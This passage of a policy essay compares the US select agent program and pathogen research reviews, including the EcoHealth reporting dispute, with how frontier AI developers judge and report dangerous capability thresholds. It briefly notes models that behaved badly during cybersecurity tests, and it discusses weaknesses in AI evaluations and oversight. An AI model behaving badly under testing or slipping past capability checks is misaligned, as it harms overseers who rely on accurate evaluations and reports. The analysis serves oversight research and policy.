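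| Period | Reports of possible theft, loss or release | Confirmed releases |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to December 2006 | 83 | 5 |
| 2007 | 71 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 | 2 |
| 2009 | 243 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 3 |
| 2011 | 247 | 1 |
| 2012 | 247 | 0 |

Confirmed releases averaged about 1.3 a year in both 2003–2006 and 2007–2012. The number of people at risk in registered laboratories was also fairly steady. CDC officials estimated that about 10,000 workers had approval in each year from 2004 to 2010, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). If laboratories had become ten times more dangerous, far more workers should have fallen ill.

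The CDC officials thought the increase probably reflected outreach and education, including new guidance on what to report. The National Select Agent Registry's *SA Gram*, a bulletin for registered laboratories, dates this guidance to 27 February 2008. Reports rose by 63% in 2008 and more than doubled in 2009. Part of the 2009 increase came from a change in counting, because the 2008 total leaves out 38 submissions that turned out not to qualify and the 2009 total includes 30 such submissions. Without these, reports still rose from 116 to 213.

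The Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Between 2010 and 2011, the incident rate in its highest-security rooms rose almost fivefold, from 0.054% to 0.261% of entries, after staff started recording pinholes and small tears in their outer gloves. Possible exposures in those rooms fell from three to one, so the higher incident rate did not mean that the work had become more dangerous.

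Most of the rise in the national figures therefore reflects better reporting. Some of it also came from unregistered laboratories, which sent in more than half of the reports by 2012. Registered laboratories reported about 110 releases a year in 2011 and 2012, compared with 83 in 2024. They may have become safer, but the number of registered institutions also fell after 2015, and these figures cannot show whether the remaining ones report as readily as before.

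### How much went unreported?

Judging from confirmed releases, laboratories reported roughly 11% of reportable events in 2003–2006. From 2007 to 2012, the program received about 150 reports for every confirmed release. If the ratio of events to confirmed releases was the same in 2003–2006, the five confirmed releases in those years imply about 750 reportable events, of which laboratories reported 83. Because there were so few confirmed releases, chance alone could put the true share anywhere between about 4% and a third.

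This estimate assumes that laboratories reported everything after 2007 and never hid an illness. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and if early laboratories hid some illnesses, the true share was lower than 11%. But the 2008 guidance may have led laboratories to report minor events that few people had previously thought reportable, so a low share need not mean that nine in ten laboratories were breaking the rules.

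HHS OIG found that 201 of 275 registered institutions, or 73%, reported nothing from 2013 to 2015. CDC worried that some of them were underreporting and might be riskier than those that reported regularly. Chance does not explain why so many reported nothing. Among the institutions HHS OIG surveyed, those that had reported in these years averaged four events each. If that was typical, the 74 reporting institutions sent in about 300 reports. Had these been spread at random across all 275, only about a third of institutions would have had none.

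Laboratories therefore differ a great deal, either in how many accidents they have or in how readily they report them. The inspector general's survey weakly supports the first explanation. Seven of the 21 institutions surveyed had never reported an event, and these were smaller, with an average of three laboratories compared with nine for the rest. Only one of the seven merely stored its agents, so the other six had some opportunity for accidents. The inspector general found no evidence of underreporting at any of the 21. That finding relied on the institutions' own answers, which nobody verified, and on the fact that CDC inspectors had not cited any of them for failing to report, although an inspector who visits months later has little chance of discovering a needlestick that nobody wrote down.

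Other channels do not make up for this. Two inspectors general run confidential systems that anyone can use to report a safety concern about select agents, but they have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

The absence of known thefts also doesn't prove that none occurred. Bacteria multiply, so someone with access could take a trace from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the inventory unchanged. Stolen model weights pose the same problem, because a thief copies them and leaves the original in place.

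### What brought the serious failures to light

For about a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent live anthrax to other laboratories, believing it was dead. Dugway had irradiated the spores to kill them, and its tests had missed the ones that survived. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew bacteria from one of the samples and told CDC. By that July, the Defense Department had counted 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries that had received live spores.

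Dugway could not report the release because it wrongly believed the anthrax it had shipped was dead. The same mistake took the shipments outside the program, because properly killed anthrax is not a select agent and can be sent without permission. Whether the list, registration and inspections applied to the material depended on an earlier judgement about whether it was dead. An outsider exposed the failure by testing the material again.

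The best-known incidents of 2014 happened at federal government laboratories, including CDC's own. In June, staff at a CDC laboratory sent anthrax to colleagues elsewhere in the agency after a procedure they thought had killed it. The laboratory's staff discovered the mistake about a week later, largely by luck, when they noticed growth on test plates that had stayed in an incubator longer than planned. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none became ill.

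Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the much deadlier H5N1 and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists there found the H5N1 after chickens died unexpectedly, and they told the CDC laboratory in May. CDC helps run the reporting system, but its own senior leaders did not hear about the contamination until July, about six weeks later.

That July, government scientists clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found old vials labelled as smallpox. At least two contained live virus. No report or inspection had revealed them in the decades they had been there, because nobody knew to put them on an inventory.

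Inspection worked better at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, where CDC suspended work with select agents in the summer of 2019 after inspectors found violations. The laboratory blamed problems with its system for decontaminating wastewater, while CDC cited national security in refusing to give a reason. The television station ABC7 later obtained CDC documents that described some of the violations as "serious". Inspectors can find this kind of failure by examining equipment and watching procedures, without waiting for an accident.

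Texas A&M University is the main example of a laboratory that knew about a reportable event and did not report it. A worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in 2006. The university told CDC only in 2007, after a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project had requested its records, and CDC might never have known without that request. CDC suspended the university's work with select agents and found other unreported exposures. In 2008, the university agreed to pay $1 million.

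The system worked as intended in a smaller case. In 2008 a routine annual test found brucellosis in a cow from a healthy herd kept next to a facility that researched the disease. The program suspended the facility's research, and the Department of Agriculture fined it $425,000. The facility could not easily have overlooked the leak, because it had to test the cattle whether or not it suspected anything.

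Delay inside institutions remains a problem. Work stopped at a high-security NIH laboratory at Fort Detrick on 29 April 2025, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. A letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) dates the incident that led to the stoppage to 10 March, seven weeks earlier. An unnamed health official told Fox News that one researcher had made holes in another's protective equipment and that the laboratory's director had not promptly told superiors, but this is only one official's account. A year later, members of Congress were still asking what the FBI had found.

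### Which features matter, and do AI rules have them?

The current AI rules have parts of the select agent system, but no single jurisdiction has put them together.

| Feature | Select agents | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List | Named pathogens and toxins | Computation thresholds identify the models. No law lists dangerous capabilities with agreed tests for them. |
| Registration | Agents, people, rooms and work, all approved in advance | The EU requires notice of large models. New York and Illinois will require statements of ownership. |
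| Inspection | Visits before work begins and regularly afterwards | No routine government inspection. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. |
| Incident reports | Within 24 hours, with a full form within seven days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027, and 2 to 15 days in the EU |
| Power to suspend | The program can stop work with an agent | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. The three state laws rely mainly on fines. |

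Registration is probably the most undervalued of these. Because of it, CDC already knows what a laboratory holds when a report arrives, so it can understand even a brief notice. Registration also helps identify institutions that don't report, and HHS OIG could determine that 201 had reported nothing only because it had a list of all 275. An AI regulator could build a similar register cheaply, since it would cover only a dozen or so companies. The EU's notices and Model Reports already provide much of the information for companies that sign its Code. The American states will know who owns a company but much less about what its unreleased models can do.

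Inspections can find problems that a laboratory has not recognised or admitted. They exposed the Fort Detrick failures in 2019 but missed Dugway's live anthrax and the forgotten smallpox. Repeat tests by a recipient in Maryland, a poultry scientist and a vet with a herd of cattle caught more of the serious errors than inspections did. The equivalent for AI is to let outsiders with proper access run their own capability evaluations. An audit of whether a company followed its own procedures might also miss a capability that those procedures had missed.

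The program seldom uses its power to suspend, so the effect of that power is harder to show. It at least gives laboratories a reason to answer CDC's letters and fix the problems inspectors find. It may also make some laboratories less willing to report.

The list is the hardest feature for AI regulators to copy. Even a law that named particular tests and scores would depend on those tests being accurate. Dugway had a named pathogen, a physical sample and a standard test for whether the pathogen was alive, and still got the answer wrong for years.

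## What happened when researchers judged the danger of their own work?

A laboratory can check the select agent list to see whether it holds a dangerous pathogen, but the list can't include a virus that an experiment has yet to create. The US government relies on researchers and the agencies that fund them to judge the danger of such experiments. They judged only four projects dangerous enough to send for the highest level of review between December 2017 and July 2025. The closest precedent for a threshold notice comes from a grant for research on bat coronaviruses. The funder concluded that a virus had crossed the threshold only after reading a report that arrived almost two years late.

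### Who decides that an experiment is dangerous?

The 2012 and 2014 policies on dual use research of concern cover 15 select agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Researchers first judge whether their own work might qualify. A committee at their institution then assesses the risk and draws up a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency approves the plan. Twice a year, agencies send a list of these projects to the president's homeland security adviser.

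A separate review for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens followed a dispute over two studies published in 2012. In those studies, scientists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH found 21 projects that included such experiments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing proposals before it funded them.

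The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined this framework. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a proposal goes through four stages:

1. Scientists assess its scientific merit, as they would for any grant.
2. The funding agency decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". If so, it refers the proposal to HHS.
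3. An HHS group weighs the proposal against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.
4. The group makes a recommendation, which the funding agency can reject.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that supports this research most, makes nearly all the judgements at the second stage. One of its program officers looks for proposals that might qualify, and a staff committee decides which to refer. The HHS group can review only what an agency sends it, so the agency considering whether to fund an experiment also decides whether anyone at the department examines the danger. The framework doesn't cover privately funded work.

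The definitions further limit what the framework covers. A potential pandemic pathogen must be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework covers enhanced versions of these pathogens but excludes naturally occurring viruses, surveillance work and vaccine development.

### What does "reasonably anticipated" leave open?

The framework does not state how likely a dangerous result has to be to require a review. One expert told GAO that some people could read "reasonably anticipated" as "more likely than not" and others as certain. Under either reading, a scientist who saw a one-in-five chance of creating a pandemic virus would have no reason to call for a review. That is a poor rule for a rare and very severe harm, where a small probability should be enough for someone else to review the work.

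Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Those at HHS and CDC acknowledged that a clearer definition would help, while those at NIH called the criteria well defined and adequate. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance, which told staff to "err on the side of inclusion". GAO saw this as a sign that the framework needed more clarity.

By September 2022 the HHS group had reviewed three proposals, all from NIAID and all on influenza. Two were for projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and the 2014 pause had interrupted, so in almost five years the framework had produced only one other referral. NIH funded the two older projects in line with the group's recommendations. It funded the third after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

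GAO also wanted to know whether the HHS group had the right expertise, but HHS did not publish the members' qualifications or explain how the group applied the eight criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in this research, and that discussing proposals openly could expose scientists' unpublished ideas. These are good reasons to withhold names and experimental details, but they don't explain why HHS couldn't list the group's areas of expertise, which is closer to what GAO asked for.

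The government's own advisers had similar complaints. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, recommended an extra review for the riskiest experiments, a public advisory body to help evaluate the policy, and oversight of research whoever paid for it. The 2017 framework adopted the extra review but covered only HHS-funded work. In March 2023 the board recommended reviewing any experiment that could turn a pathogen into a potential pandemic pathogen, even if the original was not one. It also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

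GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about its reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reported that HHS had not implemented either recommendation as of December 2025, almost three years later.

### A tenfold threshold for bat coronaviruses

The EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014 NIAID gave it a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would cause human outbreaks. The grant eventually came to about $3.7 million, of which nearly $600,000 went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, according to The Intercept (2023). Part of the work involved chimeras, viruses that combine genes from more than one virus.

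In May 2016 NIAID noticed from a progress report that the chimeras might fall under the funding pause, and asked EcoHealth to say within 15 days whether they did. EcoHealth replied that the viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), it also offered to immediately stop experiments with any chimera that grew faster than certain benchmarks, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and set the benchmark at one "log", a tenfold increase.

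NIH officials told GAO that they based the threshold on growth, as a sign that the work needed another look, because nobody had data on how virulent or transmissible these new viruses were. A virus that grew ten times as well in a laboratory could still pose little risk to people, and one that grew no better might be very dangerous.

After the 2017 framework was introduced, NIAID reviewed the grant again and decided that the framework did not cover it. Nobody had shown that the newly discovered bat viruses could infect humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and NIAID did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous. The advisory board later wanted to close this kind of gap. Because the grant was outside the framework, the growth threshold was the main safeguard in case NIAID's prediction was wrong, and its wording kept changing.

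| Date | Threshold in the grant | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Growth more than one log above the "parental backbone strain" from which the chimera was built | Stop all experiments with the viruses and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 | None, because NIAID left the term out by mistake | No duty in the award notice |
| June 2018 | Growth more than one log above "wild type strains" | Notify NIAID immediately. Further research might need review by HHS. |
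| July 2019 (renewal) | None, because NIAID decided that the new work did not need the term | No duty in the award notice |

The 2018 version dropped the explicit order to stop work and changed the virus used for comparison. None of the versions stated how to measure growth. AI companies face a similar problem when they choose a baseline for their tests.

### What EcoHealth reported, and when

In the grant's fifth year, from June 2018 to May 2019, researchers in Wuhan infected mice with chimeras. The mice were "humanised", meaning they carried human biological features that made them a better model of human infection. NIH later concluded from EcoHealth's report on that year that some chimeras had shown more than a tenfold increase in viral activity and killed substantially more mice.

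EcoHealth never sent a separate notice about this. Its annual report was due at the end of September 2019, but it didn't submit the report until 3 August 2021. If the experiment took place in the fifth year, NIH learned of the result at least 26 months later.

NIH was also responsible for the delay. Its parent department's rules required it to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found no evidence that NIH asked for the overdue report before 23 July 2021. By then NIH had been examining the grant for more than a year. In April 2020 it ordered EcoHealth to stop sending money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology because of allegations that the institute had released the virus that causes COVID-19. In July 2020 it suspended the grant over reports of poor biosafety and demanded documents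 about the institute's work, but apparently did not notice that the most relevant document was already nine months overdue.

### EcoHealth's defence

EcoHealth denied that the late report was its fault. It told HHS OIG that staff had written and uploaded the report in July 2019, but that NIH's online system locked them out when NIH renewed the grant on 24 July. It said they asked NIH for help and received no answer, and that they assumed they had complied because NIH had renewed the grant and never requested the report.

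The claim of a lockout is hard to believe. NIH analyzed its logs and found that the system never locked the user out, and that EcoHealth logged in on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. HHS OIG found no messages about technical difficulties. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had emailed NIH copies of earlier annual reports, but not of this one. In an October 2021 email about the grant, he gave a simpler explanation, that "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to" file. This is more plausible, although the assumption was wrong. In a letter to EcoHealth, NIH official Lauer (2021) explained that NIH requires an interim report while it considers a renewal, and treats that as the final year's report if it approves the renewal.

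EcoHealth's more important argument was that NIH already had the result. Daszak said the figure in the late report came from the same experiment as one in the previous year's report, which EcoHealth had submitted on time in April 2018. He had also emailed that report to NIH and discussed the grant with officials by phone in July 2018, and nobody raised concerns.

NIH's experts compared the two reports and thought it more likely than not that they described different experiments. NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth did not have them and forwarded the requests to Wuhan, but received no reply. Daszak also phoned his collaborator there, Shi Zhengli, who assured him that the experiments were the same. NIH had not received the notebooks by October 2024.

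EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had cut off the Wuhan institute's funding 18 months before asking for its records, and that tension between the US and Chinese governments had ended communication between the scientists. HHS OIG accepted that this made the records hard to get. But federal rules required EcoHealth to ensure it could obtain them, and its contract with the institute lacked the required clause giving it access. The clause might not have persuaded a Chinese government laboratory to cooperate in 2021, but without it EcoHealth had little basis for insisting.

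If Daszak was right about the experiment, EcoHealth looks somewhat better and NIH looks much worse. The experiment would have taken place by April 2018, during the one year in which the award notice omitted the threshold. NIH would also have had the result for three and a half years before objecting to it. HHS considers that the threshold applied throughout, since NIAID had set it out in a 2016 letter. It also denies that an annual report can serve as immediate notice, and HHS OIG agreed. Both positions are reasonable, but an organisation trying to comply in 2018 could have been unsure what the rules were.

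EcoHealth also argued that the award notice did not contain the phrase "immediately notify". This is true of the 2016 wording, as HHS quotes it, but the June 2018 notice required EcoHealth to notify NIAID "immediately". The argument therefore helps EcoHealth only if the experiment took place before that notice.

Finally, EcoHealth disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth at all. The experiment had counted copies of the virus's genome, including those from dead or incomplete viruses, whereas virologists normally measure growth by counting infectious viruses. The chimeras had higher counts than the original virus only early in the experiment, and by the end there was no significant difference. The experiment had used few mice, and nobody had repeated it.

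These are serious scientific points, and they may well show that the virus was not dangerous. HHS OIG did not try to judge them. But the grant reserved that decision for the government, and a reporting threshold is of little use if researchers must be convinced the danger is real before they report. EcoHealth itself had offered in 2016 to tell NIAID about any unexpected growth and then discuss what it meant. It could have sent a one-page notice that included all of these caveats.

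### How the government responded

NIH first tried to end the grant in April 2020, before it had seen the late report. It terminated the grant "for convenience", which HHS OIG found was not a valid reason under federal rules, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had to reinstate the grant in July 2020 and suspended it the same day.

The late report led to a series of penalties. NIH wrote to EcoHealth about the virus's growth in October 2021, added conditions to its other grants in January 2022 and ended the Wuhan institute's part of the project that August. In September 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and sent EcoHealth's lawyers the *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) on 17 January 2025, almost three and a half years after the late report arrived. EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak earlier that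 month. By then HHS had cited weak oversight of risky research, inaccurate and misleading information, and continuing problems in how EcoHealth managed its grants.

The case became part of the argument over where COVID-19 came from. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee published a statement accusing EcoHealth of failing to report dangerous experiments and calling a laboratory incident involving such research the most likely origin of the pandemic. Democrats on the subcommittee that investigated EcoHealth concluded that the organization did not cause the pandemic. NIH told HHS OIG that it did not believe either disputed experiment had any connection to the pandemic virus.

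The two parties agreed much more about the reporting. The Democrats also found the lockout story inconsistent with the evidence and said EcoHealth might have misled the government. They concluded that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored how well the viruses grew in Wuhan, and that the figures in both annual reports arguably showed growth above the threshold. If so, NIH missed the result in 2018 whether or not the two experiments were the same.

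HHS OIG recommended that NIH define what it means by "immediate notification", including the process and the deadline. NIH agreed and promised to act within 90 days of the audit's publication in January 2023. This is the only one of the audit's 15 recommendations that HHS OIG still lists as open. Under the select agent rules, by contrast, a laboratory that spills a listed pathogen has 24 hours to report it and knows which office to call.

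### What has replaced the old policies?

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued one policy to replace separate rules on dual use research and enhanced pathogens. Agencies had until May 2025 to prepare for it. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing the same office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also covered gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. It called for stronger enforcement, more public information, and guidance on suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready.

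NIH suspended funding for such projects in June 2025. It ended funding altogether for those in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight. GAO reported in January 2026 that the replacement policy was still unfinished, and HHS told GAO that the suspension would last until the new policy was issued.

A suspension avoids the need to decide whether a dangerous experiment is worth the risk, but somebody still has to decide which experiments are dangerous. The 2025 order made that decision more important, because a project judged dangerous now loses its funding instead of going to a committee. This gives researchers a stronger reason to describe their work as safe.

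Bills introduced in the Senate and House in March 2025 would create an independent board to review risky research and approve its funding. This would take the decision away from the agency that wants to fund the work, though the board would still need a way to find the proposals it should review. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions with grants for certain genetic research to publish their biosafety committees' minutes, which record how the committees assessed the risks.

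### Do few referrals mean few dangerous projects?

Defenders of the system can reply that HHS reviewed few projects because few were dangerous enough. In 2016, the advisory board described the riskiest research as a small subset of gain-of-function work. CDC told GAO that it does not typically fund research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it had funded none. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report thought people overstated the risks because they distrusted scientists and health officials. The American Society for Microbiology knew of no laboratory infection caused by this kind of research.

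A low number could also mean that the rules are working. NIAID's committee can tell researchers to remove the part of a proposal that would need an HHS review, and some scientists may design their experiments to avoid that review. Of the four projects that NIH had referred by July 2025, three went ahead only after changes and HHS did not fund the fourth. Researchers who expect such outcomes have good reason to choose a safer method before they apply.

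Other evidence suggests the number depends heavily on the definition and on who applies it. The 2014 pause applied to 21 projects at NIH, and only two are known to have reached the HHS group. Some of the rest may have finished, changed or never met the narrower 2017 definition. EcoHealth's coronavirus grant also fell outside that definition, even though NIAID was worried enough to set a growth threshold.

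NIAID made a similar choice about another EcoHealth proposal in 2020. Its staff noticed a possible enhanced pathogen, asked for more information and decided that the work did not qualify, without sending the proposal to the institute's own committee. In case they were wrong, the staff added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and report certain results. HHS OIG did not say that this decision was mistaken, but it recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction to err on the side of inclusion.

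NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents covered by the dual use policies. This figure is weak evidence that four referrals is a low number. The 15 agents include anthrax and botulinum toxin, which do not spread from person to person, and exclude newly discovered viruses like those in the EcoHealth grant. It also includes many projects more than once because they run for several years.

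Better data would start with how many proposals the program officers flagged, how many the committee considered, and how many researchers changed or withdrew to avoid referral. HHS already has some of this information. In December 2024 its agencies sent the White House a report on the risks they had identified in dual use projects and the steps taken to reduce them, but did not publish it. Officials at CDC and HHS's preparedness agency told GAO they supported publishing totals, such as the number of projects reviewed and the number rejected because of risk. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

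These totals would show whether researchers were redesigning their work, but not whether NIAID had missed anything. Independent experts would have to check that by reviewing proposals NIAID did not refer, without knowing its decisions. The review should cover work on newly discovered viruses as well as the 15 listed agents, and include the four referred projects to test whether the experts can recognise a dangerous one. HHS could then compare the experts' predictions with what the experiments produced. A panel could read every proposal, since there are only a few hundred projects a year. The scientists who defend the system would have a strong case if the panel would have referred only one or two more projects, but if it would have referred dozens, the low number of referrals would mostly reflect how the funder had applied the rules.

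## Can an AI developer tell when a model has crossed a threshold?

A developer can usually tell when a model is far below a capability threshold, but often cannot tell whether a model near the threshold has crossed it, which is when the answer matters most. Leading companies have sometimes said only that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. A threshold notice based on that conclusion gives a government less information than it seems to.

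### From test results to a decision

Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that would require letting someone try. Instead, they divide the work into steps and test a harmless version of each. The Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities that together suggest a model may have reached the usual biological threshold: proposing ideas at an expert level, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping to design a weapon, helping to release it, and carrying out biological research without human help.

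Inexpensive question-and-answer tests are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming it. If a model fails questions that any competent adviser could answer, the developer can stop testing for that capability. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model may describe a laboratory procedure perfectly and still fail to identify what a beginner is doing wrong. The developer then needs uplift trials and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 with expert red-teaming, an uplift trial on a virology protocol, another on a catastrophic scenario, and several automated tests.

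Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model helps people, but a small trial can easily mislead. Suppose six of ten people succeed with the model and three of ten succeed without it, so the model appears to double the success rate. If the model made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put at least six of them in the model's group about 18% of the time.

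Someone at the company then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer makes the final decision after colleagues have commented. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder, so he has a large stake in the success of the models he judges. Most companies disclose less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they had an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75%, but the median was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

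### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic's precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 rested partly on a trial in which people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic thought this was too close to the threshold to dismiss. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It applied the safeguards for its "High" level although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

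In 2026, Anthropic reached a firmer conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 and a higher threshold, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not. But in the model's system card, the document of test results published with a release, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said it did so because it was less certain, after incidents in which models had behaved badly during cybersecurity tests. An official who saw only the rating could easily have thought it rose because the model was more capable.

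Companies are sensible to act on a capability they cannot rule out, since unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a pandemic, but this makes notices harder to interpret. The same notice could mean that a model is just over the threshold, or that it is harmless and its developer had too little evidence to show this. A company that pays for thorough trials can rule out more capabilities and would send fewer notices, but a company that barely tests may also have nothing to report. The number of notices a company sends is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

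A developer that applies stronger protections as a precaution may also never determine whether its model has crossed the threshold. Once Anthropic had applied them to Opus 4, it had less need to find out. A government would still want to know, because it has to plan for what people could do with the model if the safeguards failed. A useful notice would therefore include the developer's estimate of how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, and the test results that support that estimate.

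### How many notices would be wrong?

Some notices will be false alarms even if developers are honest and the tests are good. Suppose companies produce 20 frontier models in a year and two of them are over a threshold. Suppose also that the companies' tests catch 80% of the models over it and wrongly flag 10% of the rest.

Each year, the government receives an average of 1.6 true notices (2 × 0.8) and 1.8 false ones (18 × 0.1). An average of two dangerous models go unreported every five years. The tests classify 89% of the models correctly, but more than half of the notices are false because there are nine times as many models below the threshold as above it.

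A company can change this balance by moving the cut-off, the test score at which it sends a notice. The rates in this table are also invented.

| Score needed for a notice | Dangerous models caught | Other models wrongly flagged | True notices a year | False notices a year | Dangerous models missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 3% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
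| Low | 95% | 30% | 1.9 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

Lowering the cut-off from medium to low adds 3.6 false notices a year and catches 0.3 more dangerous models, or 12 extra false notices for each extra dangerous model found. The lower cut-off is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. That is clearly true if a false alarm takes a few officials a week of reading. If every notice delayed a product by six months, companies would have a much stronger case for the higher cut-off, and a stronger reason to interpret borderline results in their own favour.

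A second test would reduce false alarms. If government testers checked every flagged model with an equally accurate, independent test, about 1.3 true notices and 0.2 false ones would remain on average. The second test would also wrongly clear an average of 0.3 dangerous models, so officials should treat a model that passes as less urgent but keep its file open. The second test would help less if it resembled the first, because testers who reused the developer's questions would probably repeat its mistakes.

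The balance between true and false notices also changes as models improve. If ten of the 20 models were over the threshold, the medium cut-off would produce eight true notices and one false one. Officials could trust nearly every notice they received, but two dangerous models a year would go unreported.

### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

The clearest public example of a disputed threshold judgement concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for this because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for what the next models can do. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress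 in one year, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

As early as May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research (METR 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people have trouble judging how much AI helps them.

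Deciding how much of the progress was due to AI was just as hard. When Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company admitting that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

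In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company was less confident of this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

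The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it suggested a comfortable margin, and METR thought it understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A rule based only on whether a model was above or below the threshold would have hidden how close it was, which was the most important fact.

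METR also spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's research through internal records and interviews with staff, but did not try the unreleased models itself. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. One of its main measures, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

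These figures are so uncertain that two careful people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold set at two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thought that it had. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

Cotra also explains why researchers' estimates of their own speed-up are hard to compare with the threshold. Overall progress depends on both training computation and better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become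 harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which sounds like six times the threshold but may be roughly what is needed to reach it.

### What METR could not publish

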